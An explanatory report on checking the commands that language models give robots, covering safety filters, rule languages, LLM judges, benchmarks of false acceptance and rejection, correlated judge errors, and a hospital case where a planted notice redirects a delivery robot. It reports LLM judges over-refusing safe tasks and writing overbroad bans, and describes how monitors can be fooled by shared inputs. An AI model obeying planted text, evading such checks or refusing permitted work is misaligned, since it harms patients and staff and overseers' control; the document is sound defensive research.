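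When a plan's sets overlap an obstacle, the program adjusts the commands step by step to move the sets away from it. If it doesn't find a safe version in time, the robot continues with its last safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof of safety follows from this rule and doesn't depend on what the language model writes. The robot starts in a state where it can brake and stay still, and at every later step it has either a newly checked plan or an older one that is still safe.

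The proof does depend on several assumptions about the robot and its surroundings:

- obstacles don't move while the robot is driving;
- the robot senses all of them instantly;
- disturbances stay within known bounds;
- the recorded data are sufficient to bound how the robot responds;
- the robot can brake to a stop and remain there safely.

In simulation, a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had no collisions in any of the six reported combinations of obstacles and plan lengths. A check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. The robot could pass within 10 cm of an obstacle, while a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed to stay 50 cm away. In a physical test, a JetRacer model car also avoided boxes on its way to a target while ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position.

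This is good evidence that a check can protect a robot from a language model without determining whether the model is right. The evidence is weaker for a hospital, where patients move and no cameras track the robot as precisely. At 0.8 m/s, the robot would also travel 18 cm during the slowest check, and engineers would have to add that distance to their safety margins.

The filter checks the model's plan before the robot moves, so it is an output validator in the sense used here. Its guarantee resembles that of a conventional safety function because it holds whatever the model proposes. The fact that the filter sits between the model and the robot is therefore not enough reason to deny it safety credit. A better reason is that the guarantee depends on assumptions, so an undetected patient can break it even if the calculation is perfect.

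#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function requires less calculation ahead. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the machine may not move any closer.

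For the hospital robot, h could be the distance d to a bed minus a margin of 0.5 metres. Driving towards the bed at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α·(d − 0.5)

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at 0.8 m/s when it is 2.1 metres away and at 0.4 m/s when it is 1.3 metres away. At 0.5 metres, it must stand still. It slows smoothly and never has to decelerate at more than 0.4 m/s², which its brakes can easily manage.

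A patient walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s also reduces h, and the limit becomes v ≤ 0.5·(d − 0.5) − 1.4. When the patient is closer than 3.3 metres, the limit is negative, so the robot would have to back away. If there is a bed behind it, no command satisfies both limits. The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot can always satisfy the condition, so engineers would then need a weaker requirement, such as that the robot be standing still before the patient reaches it.

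#### A distance rule on redundant hardware

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and SIMMIR Tech used a simpler distance rule and concentrated on running it reliably. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, had a language model read a machine-safety standard during design and help turn it into this condition:

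d ≥ v_max·T_stop + d_offset

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max is their maximum approach speed, and T_stop is the time from camera exposure to the safety decision. The last term allows for braking and could be 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. Engineers verify the condition before use, and the language model is not part of the running system.

A neural network finds people in the camera image. If someone is in the stop zone, the system orders a Category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the robot has braked to a halt. If the person is farther away, the robot runs at reduced or full speed, depending on the zone. Two identical computers run the whole process independently and monitor each other.

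Over 10,000 cycles in three workplace scenes, the average delay was between 35 and 40 milliseconds and the longest was 57.66 milliseconds. When the researchers introduced faults, the system detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. One computer could take 40 seconds to restart while the other continued monitoring. The researchers had set a long threshold for sensor faults to avoid false alarms, so detecting one took two seconds, in which time the hospital robot travels 1.6 metres.

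These delays are short enough for a protective stop, but 10,000 cycles at the average delay cover only about six minutes of operation, so a slower cycle could still occur in a year of use. The timings also don't measure how often the network fails to detect a person. The researchers aim for Category 3, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function, and for performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels. They describe their work as a practical path towards these targets and don't claim full certification.

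The rule also assumes that braking is brief. With the longest measured delay, a braking distance of 32 cm and a person walking at 1.4 m/s, the formula gives the hospital robot a safety distance of about 0.6 metres. But the person walks another 1.1 metres during the 0.8 seconds the robot needs to brake, so the robot needs about 1.6 metres. A robot arm that stops in a tenth of a second would not have this problem, so engineers can't apply the rule to a different machine without repeating the calculation.

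The system follows the form of an industrial safety function, but it uses AI both in its design and to detect people. A strict defender of conventional functions would prefer a laser scanner. The Shanghai team objects that traditional sensors can't tell a trained operator from an intruder. However, the team's attempts to recognise unusual objects and behaviour were far from ready, with average scores of 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and these parts ran on a separate workstation. Even perfect limits on distance and speed would not stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

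### When stopping causes harm

All these methods eventually rely on being able to stop the machine, or at least slow it down. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when it loses power, but a walking robot balances by moving continually. Tech Briefs (2025) explains that humanoids can become unstable if they lose power or control. A 1.7-metre-tall humanoid could hit someone standing about 1.7 metres away as it fell, so cutting its power may endanger people who were previously out of reach.

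In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, points out that mobile robots have traditionally stayed safe by avoiding contact, but a humanoid's main use is to handle things. A rule that stops the machine whenever something is close would prevent much of its work. She said in 2025 that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people, even if the robot and the people weren't touching the same objects, and that existing standards didn't cover such machines. Standards developers were working on ISO 25785-1 to fill that gap.

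Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the problem the company had with stopping its robot Digit. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but separating it from the robot created a new hazard, because Digit could fall if communication between the two failed.

Agility next added an onboard safety controller to intervene if the main control software had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting the power or when communication fails. A walking robot has to keep its balance during this stop, so some of its control software must keep working when something else has failed. Agility found that these changes still didn't guarantee people's safety, and its deployed humanoids work behind physical barriers when their movement or possible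 falls pose a risk.

This is a manufacturer's own account and gives no failure rates, but it describes problems that a sales brochure would probably leave out. It supports relying on conventional protection, since the barriers work whatever the robot's software does. It also shows the limits of that protection, because a fence that is acceptable in a warehouse is useless in a hospital corridor, where the robot has to move among patients.

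Agility wants to remove the barriers around the fifth generation of its robot and plans to detect people with safety functions that run on the robot's own computer. The company is also contributing to TS 22440 and wants the standard to require measured AI performance, detection of AI failures and monitoring after deployment. This would allow AI to be part of the safety function, contrary to the strict view. Conventional safety functions alone can protect people from such a robot, but for now they do so mainly by keeping people and the robot apart.

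### Recovery instead of refusal

Similarly, a car approaching an obstacle at speed may crash if its AI system stops steering because a guardrail has refused its command. Pandya and colleagues therefore argue that a guardrail needs a recovery action as well as a way to detect danger.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, looks beyond the next command. It estimates the best margin of safety that the car can still achieve:

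V = max over steering policies of (min over time of distance to failure)

For each way of steering, the inner part finds when the car comes closest to an obstacle or the edge of the road. The outer part chooses the steering that makes the distance at that moment as large as possible. The car can still avoid a crash if V is positive, but not if it is negative. A useful guardrail must take over while V is still positive, which may be several seconds before the command that would directly cause the collision.

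The test used a simple simulation in which a car moved at a constant 10 m/s and could steer but not brake. It had 2.6 seconds to avoid an obstacle 26 metres ahead. ReGuard, a small language model trained on the outcomes of simulated drives, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 failed in 59.4% when prompted to act as a safety filter, with minimal reasoning and no special training. A guardrail with perfect information about the car's position failed in 13.2%, so some of ReGuard's failures may have been unavoidable.

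When the researchers placed guardrails around other language models, a filter that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate. However, the simulation ended whenever that filter refused a command, so the test did not cover what would have happened to the car next. With the filter, the models completed no more drives than they did without protection. Readers of a guardrail's test results should check whether a refusal counts as safe only because the test ends there.

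The results are strong evidence that choosing a recovery works better than asking an untrained model for one, at least when braking is impossible, but they fall far short of what safety credit requires. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover and recognised only 56% of the actions that led to a failure it couldn't prevent. Its training requires a simulator that reliably reports unsafe outcomes, and ReGuard can follow only the safety definition it was trained on.

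Giving the recovery action to a person as advice worked less well. In another simulation, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, and it advised a driver played by a language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for one who listened only to urgent advice. The effectiveness of a human intervention point therefore depends on the person's willingness to act in time, even if the advice is right.

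Supporters of conventional safety functions can accept recovery actions without accepting a learned guardrail. Engineers can write and test a small number of these actions in advance, such as braking while staying in the lane, and let a safety-rated controller trigger them. The chemical plant might return to its ordinary controllers, because a sudden shutdown has its own dangers. The hospital robot could roll at 0.2 m/s to the nearest marked bay if its scanner shows a clear path, and stop immediately otherwise.

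This works well when a few actions cover most emergencies. But a humanoid carrying hot soup down a staircase may have no safe prepared action, and a learned recovery might be its best chance. On the strict view, the hospital should let the humanoid use that recovery but assume in the risk assessment that the recovery fails. If the remaining risk is too high, the humanoid shouldn't carry soup on the stairs.

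## Can a check recognise danger that depends on context?

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's heart tablets in a cardboard box on the hospital robot's tray, meaning to send them to the patient's new room, and then an alarm calls her away. Half an hour later, a cleaner sees an old cardboard box and tells the robot to take it to the waste room. The model returns:

`move_to, waste_room, 0.5 m/s`

The cleaner is allowed to give such orders, so the check on the speaker passes, as do the validator's other six checks, and the patient misses a dose.

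If the box were empty, the same command would be correct. A check that receives only the command must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them however well engineers choose its limits. Handing over a knife poses the same problem, because it is safe with a cook but dangerous with a confused patient. A check can distinguish such cases only if it also receives facts about the current state and the earlier steps. The dispute is over whether written rules can turn those facts into the right decision, or whether that takes a learned judge, a trained model that decides whether an action is dangerous.

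Any such check can pass a dangerous command, which is a false acceptance, or block a safe one, which is a false rejection. A check that blocks everything never makes a false acceptance, so test results have to include both rates.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. In that language, a rule for the tablets could look like this:

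```
rule @keep_medicine
trigger unload
check at_waste_room
      may_contain_medicine
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the robot unloads something, the program tests the two conditions. If both are true, the robot pauses and a person decides. A rule can also stop the task, start a prepared action or make the language model reconsider. This rule would save the tablets if somebody had thought to write it and if `may_contain_medicine` drew on a correct record of the box's contents.

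Wang and colleagues tested 12 hand-written rules on 250 risky household tasks from SafeAgentBench, which also has safe counterparts. One risky task is to pour water on a laptop, and its counterpart is to pour it on a houseplant. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 78.57% of the risky tasks, depending on the category. With them, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the same dataset, so this shows that rules can express these hazards, but not that an engineer would foresee them in a new building.

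They then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules from ten general guidelines and 25 examples. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which normally mean:

precision = dangerous commands blocked / all commands blocked

recall = dangerous commands blocked / all dangerous commands

On these definitions, about four of every 100 blocked commands were safe, and 29 of every 100 dangerous commands got through. But Wang and colleagues also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. Stopping 215 of the test's 225 risky cases gives 95.56%, while no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%, so the paper has probably swapped the labels for precision and recall. In that case, only about four of every 100 dangerous commands got through, but 29 of every 100 blocked commands were safe. The difference matters in a hospital because a missed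 dangerous command could injure someone, while blocking a safe one would mostly annoy staff.

The model-written rules blocked some safe actions and allowed some dangerous ones. The model turned a guideline against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Another rule let the robot heat a kettle full of wine, because the model's code didn't recognise that the contents made the kettle unsafe to heat.

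### SafeGate: a model finds the hazards and a program decides

A written rule covers only what its author foresaw. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, try to widen the coverage with a system called SafeGate, which works in stages:

1. A language model examines the command, the scene, the person the robot is serving and the robot's abilities. It looks for physical and psychological hazards, tasks beyond the robot's abilities and dangers that the finished task would leave behind. It also lists missing information.
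2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. The template contains the conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. A fixed program rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks a person if critical information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorizes the task.
4. The program combines the conditions from the templates into a contract for that task.

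The contract has three kinds of condition. A guard must be true before a particular action. For example, the record must show no medicine in the box before the robot unloads it at the waste room. An invariant, such as "the patient's tablets are outside the waste room", must hold in every state, including the last one. An abort condition stops the robot at once, for example if somebody puts another item in the box on the way. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and monitors the same conditions during the task. After a violation, the planner can't restart the robot.

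Obi and colleagues compared the first three stages with two general-purpose models and two systems based on formal rules, RoboGuard and SELP. SELP derives its constraints from the wording of the command. The researchers created the test set of 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands themselves. In the table, a request for clarification counts as a rejection because the robot doesn't carry out the task.

| Method | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 | Safe commands rejected, of 83 |
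|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0 | 40 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0 | 73 (88%) |
| SELP | 26 | 12 (14%) |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 (25%) |

SafeGate ran on GPT-4o too, so the same model made far fewer false rejections when it had to name specific hazards and a program made the decision, which is good evidence for dividing the work this way. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulator, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well.

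SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as bringing someone a bottle from the fridge when nobody has said what the bottle contains. It asked for clarification on only 28.3% of these, against 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. The order to take a closed box to the waste room is ambiguous in the same way. If the model doesn't flag the contents as unknown, no template applies and the fixed program authorises the errand.

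### PROTEA: following objects through the plan

The tablets are in danger because of something that happened half an hour earlier. PROTEA, the defence by Altaweel and colleagues, keeps track of such events. It first removes every object that the plan doesn't use from the description of the room, which shortens the input for the language model that judges each action. If the model finds the first action acceptable, a second call to it updates the state of the objects, and the judge receives the new state along with the next action. After "put tablets in box", the state lists the tablets as inside the box, and the judge receives this information along with "drop box in bin". *RoboSafe*, a 2025 paper, similarly checks earlier steps for violations that develop over time.

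The researchers built their test set by inserting harmful behaviours into ordinary plans from a pool of 750. The baseline was the same model judging the whole plan in one pass. The table shows the three models for which the step-by-step method didn't help.

| Judge | Dangerous plans missed: one pass | Dangerous plans missed: PROTEA | Alarms that were false: one pass | Alarms that were false: PROTEA |
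|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

The last two columns give the share of alarms that were false, not the share of safe plans that were rejected. With Grok-3-mini, false alarms rose from about one for every 13 dangerous plans caught to almost one for every two. The models treated walking towards a bin as a sign of harm before the robot had thrown anything away, and they classed wasteful actions, such as discarding clean towels, as malicious.

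PROTEA helped three other models. When they judged each plan in one pass, Llama 3.3 70B missed 21% of the dangerous plans, and Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4 missed about half. Tracking the objects reduced their misses considerably, even when many harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The loss of important items, which includes the hospital's tablets, was the hardest category for every model, and tracking helped most there. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate", which seems fair. A hospital would still have to test the memory with its own judge before assuming that more context improves the check.

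### RuleGraph: safety conditions inside the planning

Refusing a whole request also blocks its harmless parts. If the cleaner asks the robot to take the cups to the kitchen and the box to the waste room, the robot should still deliver the cups, even if it refuses to move the box. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a planner designed to carry out the safe parts of a request.

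A language model that has not received the user's request first turns six general principles, such as never harming anyone, into rules for the objects in the building. Other calls to the model split the request into parts, judge each part in the context of the whole and form a goal from the acceptable parts. RuleGraph then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A judge checks each plan against its rule and returns faults for correction, up to seven times. RuleGraph combines the plans in pairs and checks each combination against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies every relevant rule. If this fails, it revises the goal or refuses.

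Taheri and colleagues used two test sets. The first has 70 attacks from the RoboGuard study, and the only correct response to each is refusal. The second has 97 long instructions, most of which mix legitimate tasks with one attack. SafePlan, one of the baselines, is an earlier system from the SafeGate team.

| Method | Attacks carried out, first set | Attacks carried out, second set | Second set handled correctly |
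|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.57% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan, one judge | 4.29% | 14.43% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set that contained only safe ones. It got 16 of the 97 long instructions wrong without carrying out the attack, either by refusing legitimate work or by producing a faulty plan. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with one plan for all the rules, two attacks succeeded and the share of instructions handled correctly fell to 67.01%, so the graph accounts for part of the improvement.

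One of RoboGuard's errors in this test shows how a formal check can enforce the wrong rule. Following one instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model generated a rule against switching the oven off, and the program then correctly confirmed that the dangerous plan complied with that rule.

RuleGraph drops any rule that would make an acceptable part of the request impossible. If the judge wrongly accepts "take the box to the waste room", RuleGraph may then drop the rule that protects the tablets. It is probably also slow, because eight rules can require four levels of planning, with at least two model calls at each level. At the one to three seconds per call reported for ROSClaw, planning would take 8 to 24 seconds even if all the plans on a level run in parallel.

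RoboGuard's results vary widely between studies. It let through under 2.5% of unsafe plans in its developers' experiments, 5.71% and 9.28% here, and 39% in the SafeGate test. The SafeGate commands include dangers that come from missing information or appear after the task, while the 70 attacks come from RoboGuard's own paper. A false acceptance rate depends on the test set as well as the check, so ranking SafeGate, PROTEA, AgentSpec and RuleGraph by the figures above would be a mistake.

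### Judging from a description and judging from a picture

All four systems received a description of the objects around the robot, or were tested mainly in simulations that supplied one. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge actions when given a complete description. Its test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, and the same action can be either, depending on the state of the objects. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, caught 91.8% of the unsafe actions and rejected 6.6% of the safe ones.

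Whole plans were harder than single actions. In 243 household tasks with an average of 12 possible hazards each, the best model produced a plan that was both safe and successful 78.19% of the time. Only about half of Qwen3-32B's plans were safe, although it had the best overall score on single actions. Many of Gemini's failures came at the end, when it left an appliance on or a door open. *EMBGuard*, a 2026 paper, separates conditions that must hold at the end of a task from those that must hold before each action, such as having no electric blender in a sink the robot is about to wipe, and a validator needs to check both.

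*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models an image instead of a description. Each of its 1,512 pairs has one image and two instructions, one safe and one dangerous. In one pair, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill is dangerous because of the curtains. A model that gives both instructions the same answer gets the pair wrong, so it can't score well by being generally cautious or permissive.

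On average, 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, caught 30.1% of unsafe instructions and approved 88.1% of safe ones. They got both answers right in only 24.1% of pairs. In about four out of five missed hazards, the model's explanation left out the detail that made the instruction unsafe, such as the curtains. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but their results suggest that models have more trouble noticing the relevant fact than reasoning about it. For the hospital, a barcode scan that records the tablets in the box may help more than a more capable judge.

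These models now have successors, and training can help a great deal. After Lu and colleagues trained a small model on part of their benchmark, the share of pairs it got fully correct rose from 27.7% to 90.8% on 303 unseen pairs. Those pairs came from the same generator of images and hazards as the training pairs, so the result shows that a model can learn the skill, but not how well it would do in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

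### What false rejections cost

SafeGate's false rejection rate of 7% is the lowest in its table, but at that rate it would still needlessly stop about 14 of the hospital robot's 200 daily errands. Each stop delays supplies, and delaying a medicine can harm a patient, as discarding it can.

Dangerous commands are also much rarer in service than in a test. Let d be the share of commands that are dangerous, r the share of those that the check blocks and f the share of safe commands that it rejects. The share of alarms that are genuine is

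d·r / (d·r + (1 − d)·f)

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches every dangerous command but also flags 7.2% of safe ones, only about one alarm in 73 is genuine. In the SafeGate test, 100 of 106 alarms were genuine because unsafe commands outnumbered safe ones.

After dozens of pointless alarms, a nurse asked to confirm an errand will probably press "yes" without looking in the box. Staff may also carry things by hand or find wording that the check accepts. None of the four studies measured how people respond to refusals, so their results don't show how common this behaviour would be. But Obi and colleagues call the general-purpose models in their test impractical to deploy because they ask for clarification so often.

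The complaints would then reach whoever maintains the check. In the rule for the tablets, an engineer could change `may_contain_medicine` so that unknown contents count as "no". That would stop most of the interruptions, but the check would no longer protect the closed box. SafeGate carries a related risk because it relies on the user to add a template when none fits. If the gate is a safety control, that template is a safety requirement, and a hurried nurse would be writing it when a named engineer should approve it.

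Loosening a rule means the check blocks fewer safe actions but misses more dangerous ones. Better information can reduce both errors. For example, if a hospital records what goes into each box, a robot can take empty boxes to the waste room without asking anyone and still stop when a box contains tablets.

### Which hazards need a learned judge

Fixed rules can recognise a hazard that depends on context, because a rule can use any fact that the hospital records or measures, including facts about the past.

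| Hazard | Fact that decides it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets go to the waste room | Contents of the box | Written rule with a contents record |
| Robot goes from an isolation room to transplant patients | Earlier stops | Written rule on the whole route |
| Robot removes a patient's wheelchair | Owner's consent | Written rule that makes the robot ask |
| Robot hands scissors to a confused patient | The person's role and condition | Staff-only rule, or a learned judge |
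| Robot drives off while a patient leans on the tray | The patient's posture | Load sensor, or a learned detector, with a fixed stop |
| A combination that nobody foresaw | Unknown in advance | Learned judge |

In the scissors example, the rule "Hand sharp objects only to staff" requires only a badge reader and protects the confused patient. It also stops the robot from handing scissors to a patient who could safely use them to open a parcel. That is acceptable in a hospital, but in a home, where nobody wears a badge, the rule would make the robot of little use in the kitchen. Fixed rules can therefore cover many context-dependent hazards if people accept more false rejections. The case for a learned judge is strongest where people won't accept those rejections.

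The last row of the table requires a learned judge, but the results so far don't justify relying on one alone. It is better to let the judge add refusals and questions but not override a written rule. Even then, its false rejections matter, and a yes-or-no answer may not be enough. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model can tell when the robot can recover by itself and when the situation needs a person.

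Comparing written rules and a learned judge directly would settle more of the dispute than another benchmark on which each team tests its own system. The hospital could run both silently alongside the robot's existing checks, using the real cameras and records, while staff supervise the errands as usual. The people who write the rules shouldn't see the test cases beforehand. Clinicians who don't know either check's verdict would label every errand that at least one check would have stopped, plus a random sample of the rest. At 200 errands a day, a six-month trial would cover about 36,000 errands, of which about 36 would be dangerous if the rate is one in 1,000. If the learned judge catches several dangerous errands that no rule covers, and its false alarms are few enough for staff to keep reading them, the hospital has a reason to add it. If nearly everything it catches also breaks a written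 rule, or would with a better record of what is in the boxes, the money is better spent on rules and scanners.

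## Does the check fail when the model fails?

Written rules and learned judges both need correct facts about the box, the corridor and the order. If the planner and the validator rely on the same wrong facts, the validator can pass the planner's mistakes. A validator reduces risk only if it still works when the model is wrong, and its accuracy on ordinary commands is weak evidence that it will.

### One wrong position defeats two programs

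Suppose different teams wrote the hospital robot's planner and validator, and the two programs share no code. The robot is 12 metres along a corridor, but its position software has mistaken one doorway for another and reports 10 metres. A bed is 14.5 metres along the same corridor.

The model plans a 3-metre drive, which should end at 13 metres. The validator adds 3 to 10, calculates that the robot will stop 1.5 metres short of the bed, and passes the command. The robot hits the bed after 2.5 metres. Both programs' arithmetic was correct, the reading was recent, and the speed was within the limit.

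*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an impact shifts a robot's camera, making an obstacle appear farther away than it is. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot can no longer correct the error. A collision monitor that uses the same distance estimate may also accept the robot's path.

*Physical AI* points out that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to move and the fallback used when a check fails. If the hospital robot's fallback is to roll to the nearest marked bay, a false position sends it to the wrong place.

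### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Reliability engineers describe this dependence with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also defeats its backup. Let e be the share of commands that the model gets wrong and m the share of the remaining errors that the validator misses independently. If the shared cause defeats the validator every time, the share of all commands that are wrong and get through is

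e · [β + (1 − β) · m]

Suppose, for illustration, that the model errs in 1% of commands and the validator misses 2% of those errors. If the two fail independently, 0.02% of commands are wrong and get through. If a tenth of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the validator miss them, the figure rises to about 0.12%, almost six times as much.

| Errors with a shared cause | Wrong commands that get through, per 100,000 |
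|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 1% | 30 |
| 10% | 118 |
| 50% | 510 |

At 200 errands a day, with one command per errand, the hospital would go from one undetected error every 25 days to one about every four days.

Improving the validator hardly helps when shared causes produce most of the errors. If engineers halve its independent miss rate to 1%, the 118 errors fall only to 109. Halving the shared causes reduces the errors to 69.

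*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical beta factors of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. These values are for equipment, so the hospital can't infer β for a language model and its validator from them. If both rely on the same position reading, β could easily exceed 10%.

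### The same text reaches the planner and the judge

When the validator is itself a language model, it may read the same conversation, documents and signs as the planner. A single misleading sentence can then cause the planner to issue a bad command and the validator to approve it.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the fewest underlying faults that could affect enough judges to approve an action. Suppose the hospital asks three different models whether a patient has moved to room 15, and two must agree. If all three consult the same outdated ward list, one wrong entry is enough to produce a wrong approval. If the hospital instead asks one model three times, with a different source each time, such as the ward list, a wristband scan and a nurse's confirmation, two sources would have to be wrong.

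For the second arrangement, He and Yu count only faults in the evidence, but a flaw in the model could still affect all three answers. They rely on proofs and programmed simulations, so they show how shared evidence undermines a vote but not how often this happens in practice.

### Similar training produces similar mistakes

Separate evidence may not be enough if two models tend to misjudge it in the same way. This problem predates language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later theory explained that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs can fail on the same inputs even when they share no code.

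Language models also share training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading the judge could make it less independent of the planner.

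*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors among models, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Typical values for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3.

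None of these studies tested robot commands, so their numbers don't transfer directly to a validator, but they make it unreasonable to assume that two language models fail independently. Choosing a different model can still help. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), switching models significantly reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons. Whether the new model came from a different vendor made no consistent difference, but the study tried only one replacement of each kind.

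Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

One cited panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

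The same correlation makes a second judge much less useful. Suppose each of two judges misses 2% of dangerous commands and either can block one. If their failures are independent, 0.04% of dangerous commands get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, about 0.9% do. Adding the second judge still cuts the misses by about half, which may be worthwhile, but the hospital can't use the 0.04% figure in its risk assessment.

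### Making the check more independent

Each remedy removes some shared causes and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | False sensor reading | Misleading text | Similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
| Judge that receives no user text | No effect | Helps with the conversation, but not with text in the map | No effect |
| Fixed code instead of a second model | No effect | Helps if the text can't change the facts that the code uses | Helps |
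| Proof of who issued the order | No effect | Helps with everything the order specifies | Helps if fixed code makes the comparison |

#### Separate sensors

In the bed example, a laser scanner would measure 2.5 metres to the bed, but the map and the false position predict 4.5 metres. The validator could stop the robot because the distances disagree, without knowing which reading was wrong.

A second sensor isn't necessarily independent of the first. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about redundancy in general and suggests using protections that rely on different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths or power sources. If two cameras share a mount, one impact would move both. If the position software "corrects" the scanner's data before the validator receives them, it may introduce its own mistake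 into the second measurement.

Separate sensors also cause more stops, because their readings sometimes differ for harmless reasons, such as somebody moving a bed after the hospital last updated the map. Two readings alone don't show which one is correct, so the robot has to slow down or request help.

#### A judge that the user can't address

RoboGuard doesn't give the user's request to its rule-writing model, but the map that model uses may still contain a room name that the robot read from a misleading sign. A judge that doesn't receive the request also can't detect that the robot is going to a room nobody asked for. The hospital would need another check that compares the destination with the order.

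#### Fixed code

A check written as fixed code isn't trained on the planner's data, and nothing in a prompt can change its rules. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that, with a fixed check, the robot takes an irreversible action only if the action's preconditions are true, whatever the planner proposes. This holds even if the model invents a fact or falsely reports that a task is finished.

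The proof assumes that the sensors report the true state. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter for robot motion, and its safety analysis likewise assumes valid information about obstacles and does not cover the design of the perception system. Replacing a model judge with fixed code would therefore not help if the robot's estimate of its distance from the bed is 2 metres too high.

### Proof of who gave the order

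*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot delivering medicine to nurse station 101. Its camera captures a notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to station 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anyone, so a physical safety check passes the new plan, even though nobody authorized the change.

Their system, AuthGuard-R, keeps the order separate from everything the model reads later:

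1. Software turns the request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the limits and an expiry time.
2. An authorized person confirms the mission and signs it digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the mission.
3. Before each action, a fixed program checks the signature and compares the action with the mission.
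4. The robot acts only if a separate safety check also accepts the action.

The model may use the notice in its planning, but it can't turn the notice into a new order. If station 101 really has closed, an authorized person has to sign a new mission. That delays the medicine, but it means somebody entitled to change the destination has decided to do so.

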